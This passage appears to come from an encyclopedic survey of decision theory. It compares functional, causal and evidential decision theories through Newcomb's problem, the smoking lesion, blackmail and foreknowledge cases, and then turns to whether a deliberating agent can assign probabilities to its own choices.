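|---|---|---|---|
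| Evidential | one box | both | cooperate |
| Causal | both | both | defect |
| Functional, but conditioning on observations | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one box | one box | defect |
| Functional | one box | one box | cooperate |

The fifth row shows that one-boxing doesn't require logical nodes. An agent that chooses its policy by the policy's ordinary physical effects also takes one box, because the predictor examined that policy. A two-boxer will object, as with Spohn, that the agent can't now choose what its policy was when the predictor looked. Physical causation isn't enough in the twins' case, because their policies come from the same code and neither affects the other. An intervention affects both twins only if it changes what that code does everywhere. The same limit seems to apply to Spohn's graphs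 if his decision situation is a state of one person's mind.

Updateless evidential decision theory, in the fourth row, agrees with functional decision theory on all three problems without making any cut, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to move the cut. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory, since the two seem to differ only on problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. If so, the argument for a cut at the decision procedure depends largely on problems like the lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares would like philosophers to abandon.

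### Supposing that a function returns something else

A decision function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. To consider an option it won't choose, an agent using functional decision theory has to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, and there is no agreed account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

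Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and, after it was rejected, published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He argues that when mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever they can derive, including contradictions. An agent that reasoned this way could conclude that if its function recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty, and also that the box would contain a million dollars, or a round square. The agent's revised probabilities would also be incoherent, because it would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, which may entail that the function does not return the supposed output. Schwarz therefore doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to their theory.

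A third worry is how far the supposition spreads. Suppose the function returns B in one problem and B′ in another. An agent who imagines it returning A in the first problem must also settle whether it still returns B′ in the second. If it doesn't, the agent might choose A in the first problem because of the benefits of a different act in the second.

Soares and Fallenstein had already run into the first difficulty when they tried to make the idea precise. In one of their formal versions, a procedure searches for proofs that a certain outcome would follow if the agent adopted a certain policy, and it picks the policy with the best provable outcome. The difficulty arises when the agent is a program that always outputs "Low", in a problem where the policies High, Medium and Low lead to payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. One can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium", and since a false assumption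 implies anything, one can also prove that it would get 3 if it did. The procedure may therefore rank Medium first. This resembles Drescher's example, in which an agent drew an absurd conclusion from a choice that it knew it wouldn't make.

The problem disappears when the procedure evaluates its own options. If the procedure could prove that it would not adopt some policy, it could also prove that this policy led to the best outcome, and so would adopt it. The procedure therefore can't find such a proof, as long as its system of arithmetic is consistent. But this solution doesn't tell us what would have happened if a simpler program had acted differently, and it doesn't cover problems that involve chance.

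Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. A functional agent also needs only a small part of a general theory, enough to work out how someone's prediction would differ if the agent's function had a different output. They add that a causal agent in a deterministic world is in a similar position, because it also considers acts it won't perform. Schwarz denies the similarity. When he considers taking one box, he imagines that his decision function recommends it, which he doesn't regard as impossible.

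He suggests that the functional theorist could similarly suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is an ordinary contingent claim. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They reply that the predictor has modelled the agent's *actual* function, so the agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. That reply seems right for a twin, who would keep running the old function. It is less convincing for a predictor, who would have built a different model if the agent had been different when she examined it.

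### Recognising the same procedure

Even with an agreed semantics, an agent would have to know which things depend on its decision function. Soares and Fallenstein ask how it could recognise its own algorithm in an opponent whose code was written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Finding exact copies would not be enough, since predictors often work from rough models. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no one has a method for discovering these dependencies from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

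Ordinary causal graphs also take some judgement to draw. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a detailed physical description of a machine contains transistors but no single variable called "the agent's act". But a causal agent knows, in principle, how to test its graph. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers randomly assign acts to similar agents, in a way the predictor cannot foresee, and record the results. To find the probabilities for an updateless causal agent, the researchers would randomly assign policies instead. There is no corresponding experiment for changing what a piece of code does everywhere at once.

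The problem affects what the theory recommends as well as its foundations. Most statements of Newcomb's problem don't say how the predictor works. If she models the agent's reasoning, an agent following functional decision theory takes one box. If she looks up a gene that happens to go with one-boxing, the correlation is what Yudkowsky and Soares call merely statistical, and by their reasoning about the lesion the agent should take both boxes. An agent following evidential decision theory who knew only the predictor's record would choose the same way in both cases.

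### Whether functional agents do better

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from results. In one example, a blackmailer can release information that would cost the agent $1,000,000, or accept $1,000 to keep quiet. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Causal and evidential agents pay once she has threatened them, so she threatens them. A functional agent refuses even after she threatens it. If she mistakenly threatens 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. The functional agent would pay only if her error rate were above 0.1 per cent.

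Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who is certain never to face a similar threat again. He finds the advice not to pay "insane", because this person has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. He admits that he can't prove the advice wrong from premises that his opponents would accept.

Schwarz also disputes that functional agents do better. Among people who have received a threat, those who pay lose less. Among people in front of two transparent boxes, those who take both get $1,000 more, whatever they see. Functional agents do better only if one also counts how often different agents face each situation. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. They concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz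 says a causal theorist will answer that even Newcomb's problem is unfair by this standard, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box.

In Schwarz's own counterexample, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So the theory recommends that he have children. Someone in his position who follows causal decision theory declines and has a much better life. When a reader objected that such a chain of fathers and sons was logically inconsistent, Schwarz replied that he meant the correlation between them to be imperfect.

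Schwarz accepts that the apparent advantage of people who refuse blackmail and cooperate with their twins needs explaining, but he would explain it by what they want. If each of two prisoners cares as much about the other's sentence as about her own, staying silent is at least as good for her whatever the other does. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission has sufficient reason to refuse a blackmailer. An engineer who wanted a causal agent to succeed in a world like ours could therefore give it these preferences. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but this doesn't trouble Schwarz because he thinks such situations practically never arise.

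## Does the cut guarantee independence?

If an agent knows the probabilities in its causal graph and has no foreknowledge, deleting the arrows into its choice works as interventionists say. The agent then learns nothing from its choice about its makeup, its past or anything else the choice doesn't cause. Meek and Glymour wanted the agent to condition on its own intervention, much as an evidentialist conditions on an act, and still find the intervention uninformative. This also requires the independence to hold in the agent's beliefs. Stern argues that it can fail to hold in those beliefs if the agent is unsure of the chances or has foreknowledge of an effect of its choice.

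### Chances and beliefs

Stern illustrates the problem of unknown chances with an example that doesn't involve a choice. You are certain that rain in New Orleans on 31 July and bad air in Shanghai that day are causally unconnected. Two meteorologists have forecast both. The pessimist gives each event a chance of 0.8, the optimist gives each 0.4, and both treat the events as independent. You know that one of them is right about the chances, but you have no idea which. On 31 July, you look out of your window in New Orleans and see rain.

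Before you looked, your credence in bad air in Shanghai was 0.6, the average of the two forecasts. Rain was twice as likely on the pessimist's figures as on the optimist's, so your credence that the pessimist is right should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. Your credence in bad air then becomes

2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.67.

The rain is therefore evidence about the air in Shanghai, although neither affects the other and they have no common cause. Your beliefs, which are a mixture of the two meteorologists' chances, violate the causal Markov condition even though each meteorologist's chances satisfy it.

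One possible objection is that the graph leaves something out, such as a remote common cause of weather around the world. Stern replies that both sets of chances make the events independent, which is a good reason to think there is no such cause. The example also works with a European team winning the next World Cup in place of the bad air. Another possible objection is that the forecasts are a collider, so learning them made the two events correlated. Stern sees no reason to think information about two chances must always work this way. If the forecasts arrive at different times, for example, a modeller would naturally give each its own variable, and it is hard to see how either would be a collider.

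### From 0.5 to 0.82

Schwarz describes a decision with the same structure. Its graph is that of the smoking lesion, plus a variable for the agent's intervention that has an arrow to smoking and no incoming arrows. The agent is certain of this graph but unsure of the chances, with credence 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. On H1, the agent has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of getting cancer. On H2, both chances are 0.1. The intervention and cancer are independent on either hypothesis.

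The effect is easiest to see by imagining 200 equally likely cases, with 100 for each hypothesis:

| | Smokes, cancer | Smokes, no cancer | Abstains, cancer | Abstains, no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (chances of 0.9) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| H2 (chances of 0.1) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| Both | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

In the H1 row, nine tenths of those who smoke get cancer, and so do nine tenths of those who abstain. In the H2 row, the proportion is one tenth for both. In the bottom row, however, cancer occurs in 82 of the 100 cases with smoking and only 18 of the 100 without. Schwarz derives the same figure from the agent's credences:

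Cr(cancer) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

Cr(H1 | intervenes to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9

Cr(cancer | intervenes to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If smoking is worth +5 and cancer −100, as before, an agent that conditions on its intervention values smoking at 5 − 82 = −77 and abstaining at −18. It abstains, as an evidential agent does in the original problem. Schwarz says the agent is acting on a spurious correlation, and that the theory that recommends this isn't recognisably causal.

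The case is artificial, because nothing in it explains why the chance of smoking and the chance of cancer should be high or low together. An agent whose doubts about one were unrelated to its doubts about the other would find no correlation. But Meek and Glymour's argument needs the Markov condition to rule out correlated beliefs like those in the case, and the condition doesn't. According to Stern, they mentioned a version of this difficulty without fully appreciating its importance.

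The case doesn't refute the cut as a method of calculation. An agent can work out the effects of an intervention under each hypothesis and then average them, weighting the results by its present credences, as Lewis's formula does. The probability of cancer is then 0.5 for both acts. Smoking is worth −45 and abstaining −50, so the agent smokes. But this agent no longer maximises expected utility conditional on what it does, so it loses the agreement with evidentialists that made Meek and Glymour's proposal attractive.

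In Meek and Glymour's models, the probabilities that describe the world as it is are conditional on nobody intervening. Every intervention therefore has probability zero under every hypothesis, which might seem to prevent an intervention from favouring one hypothesis over another. Stern objects that the evidential formula requires conditional probabilities, which are undefined on the standard account when the condition has probability zero. The agent would have to ask what would be likely if it intervened, which is much closer to the counterfactual reasoning of older causal decision theories.

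### Refusing to average

Another response is to deny that the agent should average the hypotheses. Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu, in *Subjective causal networks and indeterminate suppositional credences* (2019), discuss whether a causal graph can represent what an agent believes, and propose indeterminate credences. As Stern interprets them, an agent unsure of the chances should keep a set of probability functions, one for each hypothesis about the chances, without combining them. Each function satisfies the Markov condition. In the weather example, your credence in bad air would be 0.8 on one function and 0.4 on the other, both before and after you saw the rain.

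Stern accepts that this is sometimes reasonable, but not that it is always required. If you are evenly divided between thinking a coin is fair and thinking it has two heads, you may surely have a credence of 0.75 that it will land heads. He reports a near consensus, even among those who allow imprecise credences, that an agent with precise credences in the candidates should average the candidates. The philosopher Isaac Levi also argued that any set of candidates should contain all the averages of its members, and some of those averages would violate the Markov condition. In a footnote that Stern quotes, Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu say they haven't yet decided what an agent with prior probabilities for the candidates should do.

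*Imprecise Bayesian networks as causal models* raises a separate doubt. When probabilities are imprecise, independence between two variables can be understood in several ways, and the article argues that none of them provides a compelling basis for reading an imprecise Bayesian network causally. At best, then, indeterminate credences preserve independence for agents that have no settled opinion about the candidates. Schwarz's agent has a settled opinion, since it gives each hypothesis a credence of exactly 0.5.

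### News from the future

Foreknowledge causes trouble even for an agent that knows all the chances. In Stern's *birthweight problem*, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies have better prospects if their mothers smoked, because the main other cause of low weight is a genetic disorder more dangerous than smoking. The woman must decide whether to start smoking, which she would find slightly unpleasant.

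Smoking can't change the baby's genes. But smoking and the disorder both cause low birthweight, so birthweight is a collider, and the oracle has told her its value. Suppose that a tenth of babies have the disorder and that all of these are underweight. Among the others, a third are underweight if the mother smokes and a ninth if she doesn't. Here are 1,000 women, half of whom intervene to smoke and half of whom intervene to abstain:

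| | Disorder, underweight | No disorder, underweight | No disorder, normal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervene to smoke | 50 | 150 | 300 |
| Intervene to abstain | 50 | 50 | 400 |

Before the oracle speaks, the probability of the disorder is 0.1 in both rows. Once the woman knows that her baby will be underweight, the last column is ruled out. The probability of the disorder is now 50/200 = 0.25 if she intervenes to smoke and 50/100 = 0.5 if she intervenes to abstain. If she maximises expected utility conditional on her intervention and cares enough about the baby, she will smoke. A causal decision theorist should find this unacceptable, because the woman would be smoking only to get good news about genes that she can't affect.

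Deleting the arrows into smoking doesn't remove the correlation, because the correlation doesn't pass through them. It runs forward from the intervention to smoking and birthweight, then back from birthweight to the disorder.

Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021) shows that ordinary evidence about the past doesn't have this effect. In its example, Muggsy is short, and on his planet two genetic conditions cause shortness. One also disposes people to smoke, and the other disposes them to get lung cancer. Smoking is harmless, but Muggsy would dislike it. If he abstains, he probably doesn't have the condition that leads to smoking, so his shortness is more likely to come from the one that leads to cancer. An evidential agent therefore has a reason to smoke, but an agent that conditions on its intervention doesn't, because Muggsy's height isn't an effect of his choice.

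Stern gives a more ordinary example than oracles. Someone who learns from a scan that her lungs are already black may want to use a statistical model from a journal. If the model has a variable only for the state of a person's lungs *after* they decide whether to smoke, she has to enter what she knows as a fact about the future. Stern also thinks a theory of rational choice should include advice for people who trust psychics.

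### What to do with the news

Hitchcock extended interventionist decision theory to such cases. Under his rule, the agent first supposes that it intervenes and then conditions on the foreknowledge. In an imaginary example from Stern, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that their lungs will blacken. Given that news, an intervention to smoke is no further evidence of cancer, so Hitchcock's rule recommends smoking, and Stern agrees.

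This verdict is awkward for a theory based on causation, because learning that one's lungs will blacken doesn't change what smoking does to them. According to Stern, Price used cases like this in 2012 to argue that causal dependence must be subjective if it matters to rational choice. What causes what would then be relative to an agent and depend on what the agent knows. Few, if any, causal decision theorists have accepted that conclusion.

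In the birthweight problem, Hitchcock's rule gives the evidential answer, because conditioning on the baby's weight creates the correlation. Stern (2021) proposes treating the fact known in advance as an intervention too. The woman supposes that something independent of both her choice and the baby's genes makes the baby underweight. This cuts the arrows into birthweight as well as those into smoking, so the probability of the disorder stays at 0.1 whether or not she smokes.

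Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), thinks that causal decision theory doesn't need a special rule. The agent should condition on everything it knows, including the foreknowledge, and then ask what each act would bring about. The three rules give these probabilities of the disorder for the 1,000 women:

| | If she smokes | If she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: suppose the act, then condition on the news | 0.25 | 0.50 |
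| Stern: intervene on both the act and the birthweight | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gallow: condition on the news, then suppose the act | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The figure for Gallow's rule is the proportion of all underweight babies who have the disorder, 100 out of 300. It applies when the woman thinks she is equally likely to smoke or abstain. If she came to think one was more likely, the figure would change, but it would still be the same for both acts.

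In Gallow's main case against Hitchcock, there are two Christmas gifts, one for you and one for your sister, and one contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You must put a sticker on one of the gifts, and an oracle tells you that the gift you choose will be the one with the toy. If you want the toy, Hitchcock's rule requires you to put the sticker on your own gift. Gallow thinks it makes no difference where you put it. He asks you to imagine that your sister is choosing, that she must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift, and that you can see inside both. Whatever you see, her $90 would buy nothing, because she would have the same gift without paying.

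This is essentially the argument for two-boxing again. It won't persuade a one-boxer, but a causalist who accepts it in Newcomb's problem has little reason to reject it here. The choice doesn't influence what is in the box, whether the correlation comes from a reliable predictor or a reliable oracle.

Gallow does add a condition about chances. He says that when an agent supposes that it bets, anything causally independent of the choice, including how a coin lands, should stay as it actually is. Say a fair coin is about to land, a bet on heads would win $100 or lose $50, and an oracle has foretold tails. If the agent uses the coin's chances to work out what would happen if it bet, the bet is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = $25, so the agent should take it despite the news. Gallow calls this terrible advice. Under his condition, the bet is worth −$50.

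Gallow disagrees with Stern about the blackened lungs. Suppose that nothing except smoking is likely to blacken them. If your friend hears the prophecy, smokes and dies of lung cancer, then the choice to smoke killed your friend. He thinks Stern confuses knowing that something will happen with knowing that it will happen *whatever one does*. Someone who decides not to smoke should conclude that the oracle was wrong, or that they misunderstood or misremembered the prophecy.

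Gallow also considers a choice between $1 and $100, made after an oracle has told the agent that it will be $100 richer in ten minutes. On a natural reading of Stern's rule, the agent holds this fixed under both options. Taking the $1 then has the same value as taking the $100, so the rule permits it. Stern replies that an agent certain that its foreknowledge comes from the choice it is making should also be certain that the choice isn't genuine. In that case, he says, the norms of rational choice don't apply, and it doesn't matter what the agent does. This answer is consistent with his theory, but he still can't say that taking the $1 would be irrational.

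Stern's rule also requires the agent to deliberate with more than its evidence. The woman has learned only that her baby will be underweight, but the rule has her deliberate as if she had learned that this will happen for reasons unrelated to her choice. Stern accepts that she isn't entitled to be certain of that, since for all she knows, her own smoking will be the cause. In 2021, he justified the rule by saying that a genuine choice must be uncorrelated with anything the agent already takes as settled. He later thought this needed more support, because he already required genuine choices to be interventions and it was unclear why they had to be independent in a further way.

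### Constraints on the chances of choices

The paper in which Stern tries to supply that support, *The Chances of Choices*, is forthcoming in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. He wants to preserve Meek and Glymour's idea by adding a requirement about how likely a genuine choice is. He considers two:

- *Chance transparency*: a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain of the chance that it will take each option.
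- *Chance indifference*: a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance.

Transparency allows the chances to have any values, as long as the agent knows them. With two options, indifference requires both chances to be 0.5. An agent could satisfy indifference without knowing that it does, but an agent that believes its choice satisfies indifference will also regard the chances as transparent.

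Transparency solves the problem of unknown chances. If the agent is certain that the chance of an option X is *c*, then every hypothesis H that it takes seriously gives X that chance. By the Markov condition, X is also independent, on each hypothesis, of anything Y that it doesn't cause. Therefore

Cr(X and Y) = Σ Cr(H) × *c* × P(Y on H) = *c* × Cr(Y),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses. Since Cr(X) is also *c*, dividing by it gives Cr(Y | X) = Cr(Y). Taking the option can't support one hypothesis over another, because all of them made it equally likely. If both of Schwarz's hypotheses gave the intervention to smoke a chance of 0.7, for example, then the agent's credence in H1 given that intervention would be 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.5. Its credence in cancer would stay at 0.5 too.

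Transparency doesn't help with foreknowledge. The woman in the birthweight problem can know every chance in the table and still find that her intervention is correlated with the disorder. Indifference does better because Stern treats chances as objective probabilities relative to a body of evidence, so that a fair coin's chance of landing heads is 1 relative to an infallible oracle's announcement that it will. Before the woman hears the news of the low birthweight, the chance that she intervenes to smoke is 0.5. Of the 300 women in the table who have underweight babies, 200 intervened to smoke, so the news raises the chance to 2/3, and her choice would no longer be genuine. If she treats the low birthweight as the result of an independent intervention, the chance stays at 0.5. Indifference therefore gives her a reason to use Stern's rule for foreknowledge, although the rule, not Indifference,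 removes the correlation.

The sticker case suggests that this reason isn't always available. Gallow supposes that Santa was equally likely to give either child the toy and that you are equally likely to put the sticker on either gift. The oracle's news leaves two equally likely possibilities, that the sticker and the toy are both yours or that both are your sister's, so each option still has a chance of 0.5 and indifference holds. Yet where you put the sticker is now perfectly correlated with who has the toy. Stern could still apply his rule here, but he couldn't justify it by saying that the news has made one option more likely than the other. The example depends on an exact balance, since the news would favour one option if Santa were known to prefer one child. But even one such case means that indifference doesn't guarantee independence.

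### The price of a genuine choice

People usually come to a decision already disposed to choose one way, although Stern presents indifference as common sense. A man who drinks tea on nine mornings out of ten presumably has about a 0.9 chance of choosing it today. According to indifference, he isn't making a genuine choice, even if he stops to think and decides on coffee. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, his 2026 summary of the paper, Stern acknowledges that upbringing, genes and personality dispose people in this way and that the requirement may be too strict.

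An interventionist could again advise the agent to choose for the case in which its choice is genuine. That advice is harder to accept here, because the agent must now set aside every possibility in which its makeup influences its choice or in which it is more likely to choose one option than another. For an agent with strong habits or firm values, that could exclude nearly everything it knows about how it chooses.

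Transparency is a weaker requirement, since the tea drinker satisfies it if he is certain that the chance is 0.9. But few people know such figures about themselves. Stern appeals to the view that people know their own intentional actions without observing them. This gives transparency limited support, because a man may know that he is reaching for the tea without knowing how likely he was to do so. The agent in Schwarz's case doesn't know its chances, so transparency implies only that its choice isn't genuine, not that it has made a mistake.

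Stern doesn't insist that either requirement is true. He says that if both are too demanding, there may be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory from within the interventionist approach. The argument would be a problem for those who want both causal verdicts and the evidential rule of maximising conditional expected utility. But causalists who follow Lewis in using unconditional credences in dependency hypotheses can answer Schwarz's case without restricting the chances of choices.

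## Must a deliberating agent regard its choice as uncaused?

Chance transparency requires an agent to know how likely it is to take each of its options. Several philosophers think that an agent can't rationally have such probabilities while it is still deciding. Isaac Levi's phrase for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction." If they are right, an agent may have a reason to treat its choice as uncaused even if something does cause it, because it couldn't rationally deliberate otherwise.

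In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) distinguishes a weak version of this idea from a strong one. In the weak version, a deliberating agent assigns none of its options a probability of zero or one. In the strong version, it assigns them no probabilities at all.

The weak thesis is plausible, since a diner who is certain that he will order the red wine seems to have made up his mind. But the thesis allows him to think that his choice has causes. He may be sure that his tastes and mood will determine which wine he orders without knowing which it will be. The thesis also lets him be 90 per cent sure that he will order the red. Anyone who wants to justify the cut by the nature of deliberation therefore needs the strong thesis, or something close to it.

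### Ramsey's "ultimate contingency"

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), quotes Ramsey as writing that a person's present choice is irrelevant, for that person, to anything in the past. Other people, or the same person later, can treat the choice as a sign of the past. Ramsey thought that a present action is in that sense "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency".

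Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, connect the remark with Ramsey's method of measuring people's confidence by the gambles they accept. Someone who goes to the station, for example, is betting that the train will run. Suppose we want to know how confident a woman is that she will accept a gamble A that she is considering. We could offer her a second gamble that pays 10 if she accepts A and nothing otherwise. If A is worth 3 to her, accepting both is worth 13, and she will accept both however confident she was that she would accept A. The second gamble has only made A more attractive. Ramsey accordingly wrote that whether to perform an act one is considering is not "an intellectual problem". He made an exception for future acts, because people can treat their future selves as if they were somebody else and wonder whether they will keep something up.

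Liu and Price stress that this result holds only within Ramsey's model. If the woman carried a digital assistant that estimated how likely she was to do various things, a model that combined the assistant's estimates with her own beliefs would include a probability for every option. They conclude that there is no general fact about whether agents have such probabilities, because it depends on how one models an agent.

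Price had earlier built a theory of causation on Ramsey's idea. He defines an *agent probability* as the probability of one event given a second, assuming that an agent brings about the second from scratch, as a free act. The act then has no history that could make it a sign of anything earlier. In 2007 he contrasted this with Pearl's view that agents should ignore the evidence about what they will choose. Price thinks that no such evidence exists from the agent's own point of view.

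Hájek finds this hard to believe. A diner knows what he ordered on similar evenings and what people like him tend to order. He may also notice a slight inclination towards the red wine that nobody else can detect, which gives him better evidence than any onlooker has. Price suggested in 2012 that an agent has a special authority about its own acts that trumps any mere prediction. Hájek replies that this would be a reason for onlookers to give up their probabilities, since onlookers lack that authority.

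### Betting on one's own choice

Wolfgang Spohn, who defended the strong thesis in 1977, thought that nearly everyone would find it absurd to assign probabilities to things under one's own control. One of his arguments concerns bets. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red by 4 units of utility. If he can pay 10 for a bet that returns 15 if he orders the red, he gains 5 by doing so, so he takes the bet and orders the red. If he can pay 4 for a bet that returns 6, the odds are the same but the gain is only 2, so he declines and orders the white. His choice depends on the size of the gain rather than the odds, so no odds express how likely he thinks he is to order the red.

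Levi considers an agent that prefers option *a* to option *b* and can also bet on *a*. Because it decides about the bet and the option together, it can choose *a* and win, so it should accept the bet at any price up to the full stake. If probabilities are betting rates, the agent must be certain that it will choose *a*. By the weak thesis, *b* is then no longer one of its options. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best options would ever be available and principles of rational choice would have nothing to forbid. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, calls this "death to any non trivial account of rational choice". To avoid it, he denies that the agent has probabilities for its options.

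Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to both bet on *a* and choose *a*, but unwilling to make the bet by itself. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may want to change lanes and accelerate, but she shouldn't accelerate if she might fail to change lanes. Levi answers that in his example the agent chooses the bet and *a* together, and its choice takes effect, so there is no doubt that *a* will follow the bet. He doesn't object to probabilities for acts that the agent isn't currently deciding about.

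Levi seems right about his own example, but he and Spohn both need to assume that a probability is a betting rate. Hájek is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, because he would lie awake worrying about it. The offer of a bet can change the probability it is meant to measure, and this is bound to happen when people can bet on what they are about to choose.

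Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would avoid the problem. The agent commits to a bet with no idea which side it will have to take, so the commitment gives it no new reason to choose either option. Suppose the bet returns 10 if the diner orders the red wine, and he thinks the probability that he will is 0.7. If the price is 7, both sides of the bet have an expected value of zero. At any other price, one side would lose on average, and a sufficiently cautious diner would refuse. The only price he accepts therefore reveals his probability of 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that nobody could measure probabilities this way in practice, but the example shows that a probability for one's own option can have some connection with betting.

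Hájek has further objections to Levi's conclusion that rational choice would have nothing to forbid. A rational agent needn't be certain that it will choose rationally. Even if it is certain, it may still have to work out which option is the rational one. And if two options are equally good and it decides to toss a fair coin, it ought to give each a probability of one half. Levi allows that an agent could have probabilities for its options without contradiction, but he objects that they would be a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because the agent couldn't use them to calculate expected values.

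Spohn thinks the strong thesis is intuitive because these probabilities are useless to the agent, who picks the option it likes best, however probable that option is. Rabinowicz asks why the agent should have to give up the probabilities just because they are useless. If a man had good reason on Monday to think he would order red wine on Friday, he still has it on Friday evening. Under the strong thesis, his estimate would have to disappear when he opened the wine list and return when he closed it, although he had learned nothing relevant. Rabinowicz adds that the estimates can be useful, since an agent can save time by not thinking hard about an unattractive option it probably won't take.

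People also seem to find it easy to judge how likely they are to choose an option while they are still deliberating. Hájek's diner, while still thinking about the wine, can consider himself more likely to order the red than to order the red followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. Someone choosing between two universities will naturally think she is more likely to accept one offer after its dean raises the salary by $10,000.

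Price has since suggested that a deliberating agent may have credences about its options, but that these are muted, meaning that they don't guide its decision. Hájek calls this a retreat, because a muted credence is still a credence. Rabinowicz had described a similar fallback, in which the part of the mind that makes decisions can't access predictions that another part retains. Either version could explain why an agent leaves such predictions out of its deliberation, but neither gives the agent a reason to believe its choice is uncaused.

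### What the strong thesis would do to both theories

Even if the strong thesis were true, an agent could still treat its choice as evidence. Rabinowicz points out that an agent might not assign any probability to taking only one box, yet be 99 per cent confident that the box is full if it takes only that box. The evidential formula uses this conditional probability and doesn't require a probability for the choice itself. Levi agrees that a theory built on such conditional probabilities is compatible with the thesis.

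His objection is to how philosophers set up Newcomb's problem. They say how likely the agent is to take one box if the predictor foresaw it, and to turn this into a probability about the prediction, the agent needs to know how likely the prediction was in the first place. Say that the agent is 99 per cent likely to take one box if she predicted one-boxing and 1 per cent likely if she didn't. If the agent thinks that she was equally likely to predict either, it is committed to a probability of one-boxing:

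0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

Levi concludes that these aren't proper decision problems. A one-boxer can just as easily describe the record the other way round, saying that 99 per cent of those who took one box found it full, and this avoids the difficulty.

Causal decision theory has more to lose. In the smoking lesion case, half of the smokers have the lesion, compared with 40 of the 680 people who abstain, or about 0.059. The causal agent uses 0.2 as its probability of having the lesion. But a formula that Rabinowicz gives lets us calculate how likely an agent with these beliefs must think it is to smoke:

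P(smoke) = [P(lesion) − P(lesion | abstain)] / [P(lesion | smoke) − P(lesion | abstain)]

= (0.2 − 0.059) / (0.5 − 0.059) ≈ 0.32

This is the proportion of smokers in the population. If the agent isn't allowed to have a probability of smoking, it isn't allowed to have a probability of 0.2 for the lesion either, even if its doctor has just told it that a fifth of people have one. Hájek points out that, in general, when acts are correlated with dependency hypotheses, an agent without probabilities for its acts can't work out their causal expected utilities. In the original case, the agent doesn't need these probabilities, because smoking is better by the same amount whether or not it has the lesion. But if smoking were pleasant only for people with the lesion, it couldn't compare its options without them.

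A defender of the strong thesis could answer that the agent should reject the conditional probabilities. If a present choice is irrelevant to the past for the person making it, the lesion is equally likely whether the agent smokes or abstains. The formula's denominator is then zero, and no probability of smoking follows from the 0.2. This position is consistent, but it depends entirely on Ramsey's claim of irrelevance, which evidentialists deny and which the ban on self-prediction does not help to establish.

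### Beliefs that make themselves true

James Joyce defends the causal treatment of Newcomb's problem without the strong thesis. He argued against Levi in 2002 that agents have beliefs about their own acts while they deliberate, and that these beliefs are self-fulfilling. If a diner's belief that he will order the red wine leads him to order it, he needed no prior evidence for the belief. He could equally well have adopted the belief that he would order the white.

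Joyce concludes that a rational agent, while deliberating, may ignore any evidence it has about what it is likely to do. He calls this the *Evidential Autonomy Thesis*. The agent may have such evidence, and even probabilities for its options, but it isn't bound by them. In a reply to Hájek, Katia Vavova likewise describes the debate as about whether a deliberator may take such evidence into account, whereas Hájek focuses on whether it may have credences about its options at all.

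Liu and Price consider Joyce's dispute with Levi largely verbal, because what Joyce calls a belief Ramsey would have called an intention. They think both sides are responding to a phenomenon called *transparency*. For example, someone who wonders whether she believes that it is raining looks at the weather rather than examining her own mind. Similarly, an agent that wonders what it will do next usually answers by considering what to do.

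A case in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) shows the difference between these two ways of answering. A student volunteers for an experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip that lets them control his thoughts. They tell him they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. He can predict that he will go for a walk, but he hasn't decided to. Deciding to go would also give him a view of his future, but one based on his reasons for walking instead of on evidence that he will.

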